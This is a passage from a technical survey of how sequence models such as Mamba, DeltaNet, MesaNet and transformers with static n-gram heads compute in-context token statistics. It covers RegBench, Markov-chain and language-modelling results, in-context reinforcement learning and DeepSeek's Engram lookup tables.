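Bondaschi and colleagues prove that a simplified version of Mamba can implement this procedure exactly for any finite vocabulary. For a vocabulary of S tokens, a window of two tokens and a state of 2S × S numbers are enough, or 648 numbers when S is 18. The trained models had the main features of the construction. Their decay factor was close to 1, so the state kept all the counts, and the current token retrieved almost nothing from the other rows.

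Removing the convolution made the full model fail, while a simplified model with the convolution but no gating or non-linear activations did as well as the full one. The sequences A A B B A and A B A B A show why the convolution matters. Both contain three As and two Bs and end in A, but in the first, A was followed once by A and once by B, while in the second it was followed twice by B. A state that adds up single tokens without decay would be the same for both, so it could not give the right order-1 prediction for each.

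For order k, the window must cover at least k + 1 tokens, namely the context and the token that follows it. Experiments at orders 1 to 4 agreed with this rule. The evidence for different orders and vocabularies is not equally strong:

| Setting | Evidence that one layer of Mamba learns smoothed counts |
|---|---|
| Order 1, any finite vocabulary | proof that suitable weights exist |
| Orders 1 to 4, two tokens | experiments |
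| Larger vocabularies | experiments that Bondaschi and colleagues describe as giving the same result |
| Orders above 4 | neither a proof nor a reported experiment |

Their summary says that one layer learns the optimal estimator "for all Markov orders", but a model of fixed size cannot do this. A further theorem in the same paper gives a lower limit on the state. Suppose that a recurrent model of any depth has d numbers in its state, each with p bits, and that on long inputs it stays within ε of the optimal prediction for random two-token chains of order k. Then

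d × p ≥ 2^k × (1 − 3ε) × log(1/ε)

With ε = 0.01 and logarithms to base 2, this comes to about 26 bits at order 2, 1,650 bits at order 8 and 422,000 bits at order 16. The state would need at least one 32-bit number at order 2, 52 at order 8 and about 13,200 at order 16. The limit is therefore very weak at the orders in the experiments but becomes severe at higher orders.

Bondaschi and colleagues contrast this exponential growth with transformers, whose width need not grow exponentially with the order k. But the comparison covers only the width of the vectors and leaves out the keys and values that a transformer stores for each token. The theorem applies to inputs long enough to contain the possible contexts many times, which means far more than 2^k tokens, and the transformer keeps all of them. For a low-order chain, the recurrent model needs less memory. With a vocabulary of two tokens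 and order 4, it can replace thousands of stored positions with a table of 32 counts.

An input-dependent decay helps when old counts become irrelevant. In another experiment, a special token appeared with probability 0.01 at each step, and the process then switched to a new random chain, so the best strategy was to discard all counts at each switch. Mamba learned to do this by setting its decay factor to zero at the special token and to one everywhere else. RetNet could not do the same because its decay factor is fixed.

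The convolution also helped on ordinary text. Bondaschi and colleagues trained models with about 14.5 million parameters on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

| Model | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 30.68 | 27.55 |
| Transformer | 29.28 | 28.67 |

Mamba-2 outperformed the transformer but fell behind it when the convolution was removed from Mamba-2. The convolution mattered less in deeper models, perhaps because other layers can take over its role. Gating was also important on text, although it had made little difference on Markov chains.

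These results are hard to square with the finding that no one-layer model did well on RegBench, including Mamba. If the window is long enough, a single layer should be able to count pairs of symbols there too. Several differences could be responsible:

- The Markov experiments mostly used two tokens. A full table of counts has 32 entries for two tokens at order 4 but 5,832 for 18 tokens at order 2.
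- The random Markov process can supply new chains throughout training, while the RegBench models saw the same problems hundreds of times and could memorise them.
- The formulas for Mamba in Akyürek and colleagues' paper do not include the convolution, so it is unclear whether their version had one.

Neither paper varies these factors one at a time. However, the Markov results show that a recurrent model can compute in-context counts, at least for small vocabularies.

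### RegBench results since 2024

Later linear-time models have improved on the 2024 results by changing how they write to the state. DeltaNet first removes part of what the state already holds under the current key, then stores the new value. If the key has length 1, the value that the state returns for this key becomes

new value = (1 − β) × old value + β × current value

where β now stands for a write strength between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the input. The rule corrects errors that arise when different contexts have overlapping keys. It also turns the stored statistics into a moving average. Suppose that a context is followed by a, a and then c, and that β is 1/2 each time. The state then gives a weight of 3/8 to a and 1/2 to c, although a was twice as frequent. An exact average would need a β of 1/n at the nth occurrence, so the model would have to know how often the context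 had occurred.

*Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* reports strong accuracy for DeltaNet on RegBench compared with the baselines. But a model can achieve high accuracy through recall alone, without estimating any probabilities. With β = 1, DeltaNet would return the symbol that followed the context the last time it appeared. If the context identifies the automaton's state, that symbol is always legal, so accuracy would be perfect.

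*MesaNet* (2025) makes the strongest claim for a linear-time model. It reports that MesaNet performs on par with transformers and better than other linear models on RegBench, in a set-up that follows Akyürek and colleagues. The paper calls the approach "locally optimal test-time training", meaning that the layer fits itself to the input while processing it. This could in principle recover the count estimate. If a layer finds the least-squares fit from keys to values, and every context has its own key direction, the best value for a context is the average of the tokens that followed it. This average contains exactly the frequencies that an n-gram head computes.

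Ordinary attention weights include a roughly uniform share for every position, which dilutes the important positions as the input grows. ZeroS, another form of linear attention, subtracts this share, so its weights add up to zero and the negative ones can cancel the contribution of positions that do not match. The RegBench test replaced only the attention layers of the original set-up with ZeroS. *ZeroS* reports higher accuracy than GLA, RetNet and RWKV, but its discussion of this test does not claim a lead over transformers.

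| Model | Year | Reported result on RegBench |
|---|---|---|
| RetNet and GLA | 2024 | far behind transformers on accuracy and total variation distance |
| DeltaNet | 2024 | strong accuracy compared with the baselines |
| MesaNet | 2025 | on par with transformers |
| ZeroS | 2026 | more accurate than GLA, RetNet and RWKV |

The gap has therefore narrowed and, judging by MesaNet, may have closed for some models. But these results do not show that recurrent models now estimate the probabilities as well as transformers do. The published results for DeltaNet and ZeroS include only accuracy, and the ZeroS scores are the best from a hyperparameter search, reported without error bars.

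The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* notes that recent models differ in more than their update rules. Most of them include short convolutions, which earlier linear-attention models generally lacked, and their feed-forward layers differ too. A convolution can supply the preceding tokens that counting requires, so it may account for some of the progress since 2024. A fair test would be to give RetNet and GLA the same convolution as the newer models, train all of them on the same problems and compare their total variation distances. Akyürek and colleagues took a more direct approach and added fixed n-gram layers to RetNet and GLA.

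## Building n-gram heads into networks

If RetNet and GLA do badly on RegBench because they compare contexts poorly, a layer that compares contexts for them should close the gap. Akyürek and colleagues built such a layer, the static n-gram head. It replaces both parts of the learned circuit, the copying heads and the n-gram head, with a fixed rule that compares the input tokens directly. Training adjusts only what the layer does with the vectors it retrieves.

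### The matching rule

At position i, a static head of order k attends to an earlier position j if the k tokens that end at i are the same as the k tokens that end just before j:

x(i − r) = x(j − 1 − r) for r = 0, 1, …, k − 1, with j < i

In the paper's formula, r runs from 1 to k. Read literally, this would leave out the current token and compare only older ones. However, the code in the paper's appendix follows the rule above and includes the current token.

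Consider once more the input a b c c b a b a c a b with k = 2. For the last position, number 11, the code works as follows:

1. It compares every token with every earlier token and records the matches in a table. Position 11 holds b, so its row has marks at positions 2, 5 and 7.
2. It shifts a copy of the table by one row and one column, so that the copy shows where the preceding tokens agree. In the copy, row 11 has marks at 2, 7 and 9, because an a comes just before each of them.
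3. It keeps the positions that have marks in both tables, which are 2 and 7. A head of order 3 would use a third table.
4. It moves these marks one place to the right, to the tokens that came next. These are the c at position 3 and the a at position 8.
5. It divides the row by its number of marks, so each of the two positions gets a weight of 1/2.

The layer then averages the vectors at these positions and combines the result with the current position's own vector:

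output(i) = W₁ h(i) + W₂ × average of h(j) over all matches j

Here h is the vector the layer receives, and W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. If the vectors have d coordinates, the layer has 2d² parameters, or about 2.1 million for d = 1,024. An ordinary attention layer has about twice as many because it also has query and key matrices. The static head has neither, so it can match order-3 contexts from the first training step. The rest of the network only has to learn how to use what the head retrieves.

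When no earlier context matches, the average is a vector of zeros. In the example this happens at order 3, because "c a b" has not occurred before. The code also misses one count when a token repeats. At the second c in "c c", the token that followed the first c is the current token, which the condition j < i excludes. The network still receives that token through W₁ h(i).

The static head corresponds to the hard-matching limit of the learned heads that D'Angelo and colleagues analysed, so any smoothing must come from elsewhere. Akyürek and colleagues insert heads of orders 1, 2 and 3 one after another, which lets later layers mix the three estimates. However, like any head that averages over its matches, each one outputs frequencies without the counts used to compute them.

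### Results on random languages

Akyürek and colleagues inserted the static heads after the first layer of RetNet and GLA and trained the models on 2,500 RegBench problems:

| Model | Total variation distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 0.392 | 0.800 |
| RetNet with order 1 | 0.310 | 0.814 |
| RetNet with orders 1 and 2 | 0.229 | 0.925 |
| RetNet with orders 1, 2 and 3 | 0.217 | 0.940 |
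| GLA | 0.624 | 0.526 |
| GLA with order 1 | 0.302 | 0.819 |
| GLA with orders 1 and 2 | 0.211 | 0.929 |
| GLA with orders 1, 2 and 3 | 0.207 | 0.946 |
| Transformer without static heads | 0.203 | 0.926 |

A single order-1 head, in effect a ready-made induction head, more than halved GLA's total variation distance. Order-1 and order-2 heads together closed 98% of GLA's gap to the transformer on this measure and 86% of RetNet's. RetNet's accuracy hardly changed until it had the order-2 head, then rose by 11 percentage points. That fits with one symbol often being too few to identify the automaton's state and two usually being enough.

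The third order adds much less. It lowers the distance by 0.012 for RetNet and 0.004 for GLA, and raises accuracy by 1.5 and 1.7 points, which puts both models above the transformer. The rarity of longer contexts probably explains this pattern. In an average problem, a given path of three edges occurs only about three times. Three examples give a poor estimate of the probabilities, but if the context identifies the state, every symbol that followed it must be legal. The longer context therefore helps the model avoid illegal symbols more than it helps with the exact probabilities. The paper doesn't report variation across random seeds, so the smallest of these differences may be due to chance.

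These results complement the evidence from attention maps because the researchers changed the mechanism and measured the effect on predictions. They show that in-context matching is enough to bring two weak architectures almost level with a transformer, but not that the transformer itself works this way. The test also doesn't control for size. Each added order adds a layer with 2d² parameters, and Akyürek and colleagues did not run RegBench with three order-1 heads for comparison. The short convolutions of newer recurrent models might also have closed part of the gap.

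How much of a network does this task need beyond the n-gram statistics? Akyürek and colleagues' learned combination of n-gram frequencies, which has no attention layers, suggests that it needs little. Three versions of it received different information:

| Predictor | Distance from the true distribution, first 100 symbols |
|---|---|
| Combination of n-gram frequencies | 0.34 |
| Combination of yes-or-no marks for whether each symbol has followed the context | 0.35 |
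| 12-layer transformer | 0.36 |
| Combination of raw counts | 0.48 |

The two best versions did slightly better than the transformer on these early symbols. The yes-or-no marks work well because legal symbols are always equally likely in RegBench, so predicting the next symbol requires only which symbols are possible, not how often each has occurred. Raw counts did much worse, perhaps because they grow along the input and a small network handles their changing scale poorly. An averaging head thus loses little on this benchmark by discarding counts, but the number of examples behind an estimate would matter more on data with unequal probabilities.

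### Language modelling at one scale

To test whether the heads also help with ordinary text, Akyürek and colleagues trained language models with 340 million parameters on 7 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of mostly web text. This time they kept the number of parameters equal. They added normalisation and a small feed-forward network to each static head, so that three n-gram layers together had 12d² parameters, as many as one standard transformer layer. They then replaced the second layer of each model with one set of three n-gram layers, and the second-to-last layer with another.

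| Model | Perplexity without static heads | Perplexity with static heads | Reduction in loss per token (natural-log units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, orders 1, 2 and 3 | 16.96 | 15.82 | 0.070 |
| RetNet, orders 1, 2 and 3 | 16.55 | 15.86 | 0.043 |
| GLA, orders 1, 2 and 3 | 15.65 | 15.24 | 0.027 |
| GLA, order 1 three times | 15.65 | 15.54 | 0.007 |

The last row is a control with the same number of n-gram layers and parameters as the row above it, but every head matches only one token. Perplexity fell by 0.11 with these heads and by 0.41 with the mixed orders, so most of GLA's gain depends on matching longer contexts. Because Akyürek and colleagues ran this control only for GLA, it is unclear how much of the transformer's larger gain comes from longer contexts.

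The transformer gained the most, which is surprising because it is the only one of the three architectures that readily learns n-gram heads. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that current models do not learn this mechanism well from text, particularly at this size. Short training could also explain the gain. Training lasted about 14,000 steps, with half a million tokens per batch, and a transformer has to form its copying heads before it can match long contexts, while the static heads work from the start. If that is the reason, the gain should shrink with longer training.

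The transformer also had the most room to improve, since it started with the highest perplexity of the three. Even with static heads, its perplexity was 15.82, still higher than the unmodified GLA's 15.65.

These layers helped more than the layers they replaced, but the comparison used only one model size and one dataset, so it does not show whether the advantage would grow or disappear in larger models. Average perplexity also does not show which tokens became easier to predict. If the transformer's whole improvement came from one token in twenty, the probability it assigned to those tokens would have risen about fourfold on average. Code, which repeats names often, might benefit more than news text.

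Akyürek and colleagues planned to extend the experiments to larger models and more tokens. The later designs described below apply the idea to other tasks and don't repeat this comparison at a larger scale. Evidence from Mistral-7B gives some reason to expect a smaller benefit in larger models. Oskin found that a count of the tokens that followed earlier occurrences, computed from the text alone, reproduces what Mistral-7B gets from attending to matching tokens. A static head could supply this count with little computation, but the model has already learned to obtain the same information. A static head could not choose between passages by content, as some of Mistral's heads do.

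### Costs in training and in use

The code compares all pairs of positions, so its work grows with the square of the input length. It stores the comparisons in a table of 64-bit integers, which takes up about 34 megabytes for a sequence of 2,048 tokens and 8.6 gigabytes for 32,768. A head of order k needs k of these tables before it combines them. For RetNet or GLA, this quadratic growth removes the main advantage over attention, at least during training.

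However, the rule does not require such a table. It depends only on the tokens, so a model could compute the matches once and share them between layers, and a sorted list of contexts would avoid most of the comparisons.

When the model generates text one token at a time, Akyürek and colleagues propose to store the contexts in a trie, a tree in which each path from the root spells out a sequence of tokens. To reproduce the head's output, the node for each context would hold the sum of the vectors that followed it and their number. In the example, the node for "a b" holds the sum of the vectors at positions 3 and 8 and the number 2. At each step, the model would:

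1. follow the last k tokens to their node and divide the sum by the number;
2. add the current position's vector to the node of the context that ended one token earlier.

Lookup time depends on k, not on the length of the input, so Akyürek and colleagues expect little overhead for recurrent models.

The memory saving is less certain, because it depends on how often contexts repeat. Short contexts repeat often in RegBench problems, so the tries stay small. In ordinary text, most three-token contexts are new, so the order-3 trie would store almost one vector of d numbers per token, about half of what an ordinary attention layer stores. A recurrent model with static heads therefore no longer has a fixed-size memory, which is also why it can avoid the limits on copying and counting that apply to a fixed state.

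*Zoology* had also inserted sparse attention layers into models without softmax attention, for efficiency. According to Akyürek and colleagues, these layers attend to the same positions as an order-1 static head but learn how much weight to give each one. The static head weights all matches equally, so after a common word such as "the", it averages over every token that has followed "the" so far, however old or irrelevant. Matching a longer run of preceding tokens reduces this problem, but only when that run has occurred before.

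### Paraphrase, repetition and softer matches

Exact matching treats any difference between tokens as a complete mismatch. Suppose a document contains "The committee rejected the budget" and later reaches "the panel turned down the". An order-1 head finds two earlier occurrences of "the", followed by "budget" and "panel", and gives them equal weight. An order-2 head finds no earlier match for "down the". A person would see that "turned down the" means much the same as "rejected the" and expect "budget". Capitalization also matters, because "The" and "the" are usually different tokens.

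One remedy is to match similar sequences as well as identical ones. In *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models*, Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024) add a hand-built induction head to a conventional n-gram model, aiming for a model that people can inspect and that needs little compute to run. Akyürek and colleagues work in the opposite direction, adding n-gram matching to neural networks.

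The later version, *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (2025), describes the module as combining two searches through the input, one for exact n-gram matches and one for similar sequences according to a neural similarity metric. The second search could find "rejected the" in the example.

Because the module retrieves passages, a user can see which parts of the input led to a prediction. The exact search is more transparent than the fuzzy search, because anyone can check that two sequences contain the same tokens, while the fuzzy search uses a neural network to measure similarity. The fuzzy search can also retrieve passages that resemble the current text but continue differently, so the model has to balance exact and fuzzy matches.

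Repeated text causes a different problem, which softer matching does not solve. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) points out that matching by content may not identify which occurrence a model should copy next. Suppose a model with an order-2 head has to copy the string a a a a b. In the original string, "a a" occurs three times, followed twice by a and once by b. Once the model has written "a a", the match does not determine how many more a's to write. Raising the order helps only with shorter runs, because an order-k match is still ambiguous in a run of k + 1 identical tokens.

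To copy such strings reliably, a model needs information about position. *Copying Under Repetition* studies how this information can reach the output by changing either the attention weights or the values that attention copies. The weights of a static head do not depend on position, so any information about position must already be in the vectors that the head averages.

Other designs learn which position to use entirely from training. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a second output head, which assigns probabilities to positions in the input instead of words in the vocabulary. The ordinary output head has one extra entry, whose probability determines how much the model relies on copying. The copying head can return some of that probability to the ordinary head if no position is suitable. If the extra entry has probability 0.6 and the copying head returns 25% of it, copying accounts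 for 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% of the prediction and the ordinary head accounts for the rest.

This design doesn't require the preceding tokens to match, so it is not an n-gram head. But like static heads, it needs a way to handle inputs that contain no useful precedent. A static head returns zeros, which later layers must interpret. The copying head can only produce tokens already in the input, so it would have to copy a wrong token if it couldn't hand the prediction back.

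### Reinforcement learning from past episodes

Researchers have also used static n-gram heads outside language, in reinforcement learning, where an agent takes actions in an environment and learns from the rewards. Algorithm Distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a transformer on the learning histories of many such agents, from their first attempts to their best play. The transformer can then improve at a new task by using the record of its own attempts, without any change to its weights. The method needs a lot of data, because someone has to train a great many agents first.

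Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, inserted Akyürek and colleagues' layer into a 20-million-parameter transformer of this kind. Each input token combines the last action, the last reward and the current state. The head can match either the whole combination or only the state.

With state matching at order 1, the head looks for an earlier time the agent was in the same state. If there is one, the head retrieves the token that came next, which contains the action the agent took there, the reward it received and the state it reached. The network therefore doesn't have to learn how to look up what happened last time.

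Most of the tests used two grid worlds with 81 squares each. In Dark Room, the agent must find an invisible goal square and gets a reward for every step it spends there. In Key-to-Door, it must first find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The researchers tested the models on goals absent from the training data.

They also measured how hard it was to find good training settings, by trying random combinations and calculating the best result expected after a given number of trials. In Dark Room, with 60 training goals and 1,000 learning histories, the model with n-gram layers needed just over 20 trials to reach the best performance, while the ordinary model needed more than 400. With only 10 training goals, neither model learned to find new goals.

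The headline claim is that the method needs 27 times less data, but it does not come from a matched experiment. Zisman and colleagues generated 7.5 million steps of experience for Key-to-Door. They compared this with 204.8 million steps, an estimate that they calculated from the description of the original Algorithm Distillation experiment:

| Experiment | Tasks | Episodes per task | Steps per episode, at most | Total |
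|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | 2,048 | 2,000 | 50 | 204.8 million |
| With n-gram layers | 750, drawn from 100 different ones | 200 | 50 | 7.5 million |

The original researchers may not have needed all their data, and the two projects may have differed in other ways. The baseline in the n-gram paper, trained on the same small dataset, did not perform well, so the layers do help when data are scarce. A direct comparison in the same paper suggests a smaller reduction in data, by a factor of four. The model with n-gram layers performed about as well with 128 training goals as the ordinary model did with 512.

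Camera images are harder to match, because a slight turn of the camera changes almost every pixel. For a three-dimensional version of the tasks, Zisman and colleagues first trained a separate network to compress each image into a 4 × 4 grid of code numbers. Two images match if all 16 numbers agree. With these codes, the n-gram layers brought improvements similar to those in the grid worlds. The codes provide the discrete tokens that n-gram matching needs, but the results then depend on whether the codes ignore irrelevant differences between images while keeping the relevant ones. The researchers leave continuous measurements, such as a robot's joint angles, to future work.

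Two further tests in the three-dimensional Dark Room help explain the gains:

| Version of the n-gram layer | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| Order 1 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| Orders 1 and 2 | 0.71 ± 0.01 |
| Orders 1 to 3 | 0.76 ± 0.05 |
| Shuffled matches | 0.51 ± 0.03 |
| No n-gram layer, run for comparison with the shuffled matches | 0.52 ± 0.02 |

Shuffling the match table made the layer attend to the wrong positions. Zisman and colleagues present the result as evidence that a faulty table does no harm. The result also shows that an extra layer does not help by itself, so the benefit must come from correct matches.

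The n-gram order of the matches made no significant difference. This is plausible in Dark Room, where the agent's current square alone determines what each action will do. These experiments therefore support building in an ordinary induction head, but unlike the results on RegBench and SlimPajama, they give no evidence that matching longer contexts helps.

### N-gram tables stored in the weights

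Some recent language models contain n-gram modules that work quite differently. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents Engram, developed by researchers at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Engram also looks at the last few tokens at each position, but it uses them to look up a vector in a large table that the model learned during training and that stays the same for every input.

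Engram's lookup first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitalization, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%. It then takes the last two tokens, the last three, and so on up to a maximum. A table with a row for every possible sequence would be far too large, so Engram uses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a sequence into a row number, and many sequences share the same row. It uses several hash functions because two sequences that share a row under one function will usually have different rows under another. Finally, the model compares the retrieved vector with its current hidden vector and multiplies the retrieved vector by a number between 0 and 1, which can suppress it if it does not fit the context.

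Engram and an n-gram head handle an invented phrase such as "the Vellmar Ostrin protocol" differently. When "Vellmar Ostrin" appears for the second time, a static head of order 2 retrieves "protocol" from the first occurrence. Engram returns the same vector both times, and since the phrase was not in the training data, this vector reflects whichever other sequences share the phrase's table rows. For a phrase that was common in the training data, the table is useful from the first appearance.

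| | Static n-gram head | Engram |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the information | the current input | the training data |
| Context orders | 1 to 3 in the experiments | 2 up to a chosen maximum |
| A context's first appearance in the input | no match | the row learned in training |
| A later appearance | what followed it earlier in the input | the same row |
| Storage | grows with the input | fixed after training |

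The word "static" has two meanings here. *Memory Grafting* (2026), which builds on Engram, calls the retrieved vector a "static memory vector", meaning that its stored content does not change. In a static n-gram head, only the matching rule is fixed, and the content comes from the input.

Cheng and colleagues tested Engram at a much larger scale than the work described above used for static heads. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each token activates only a few of many feed-forward networks, and moved some of the inactive parameters from these networks to the n-gram table. Moving about 20–25% of these parameters worked best. A 27-billion-parameter model with the table scored 3.4 points higher on the knowledge test MMLU and 5.0 points higher on the reasoning test BBH than an equally large model without it that used the same amount of compute.

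It also became better at finding information within long inputs. Its score on a test of retrieving several facts hidden in a long text rose from 84.2 to 97.0, even though the table cannot contain those facts. Cheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to attention having more capacity for distant information once it no longer has to process common local phrases. A module without any in-context matching can thus improve in-context retrieval indirectly. Better retrieval after adding an n-gram layer therefore does not by itself show that the layer's own matches are responsible. Separating the two effects requires controls such as Zisman and colleagues' shuffled table or Akyürek and colleagues' order-1 heads.
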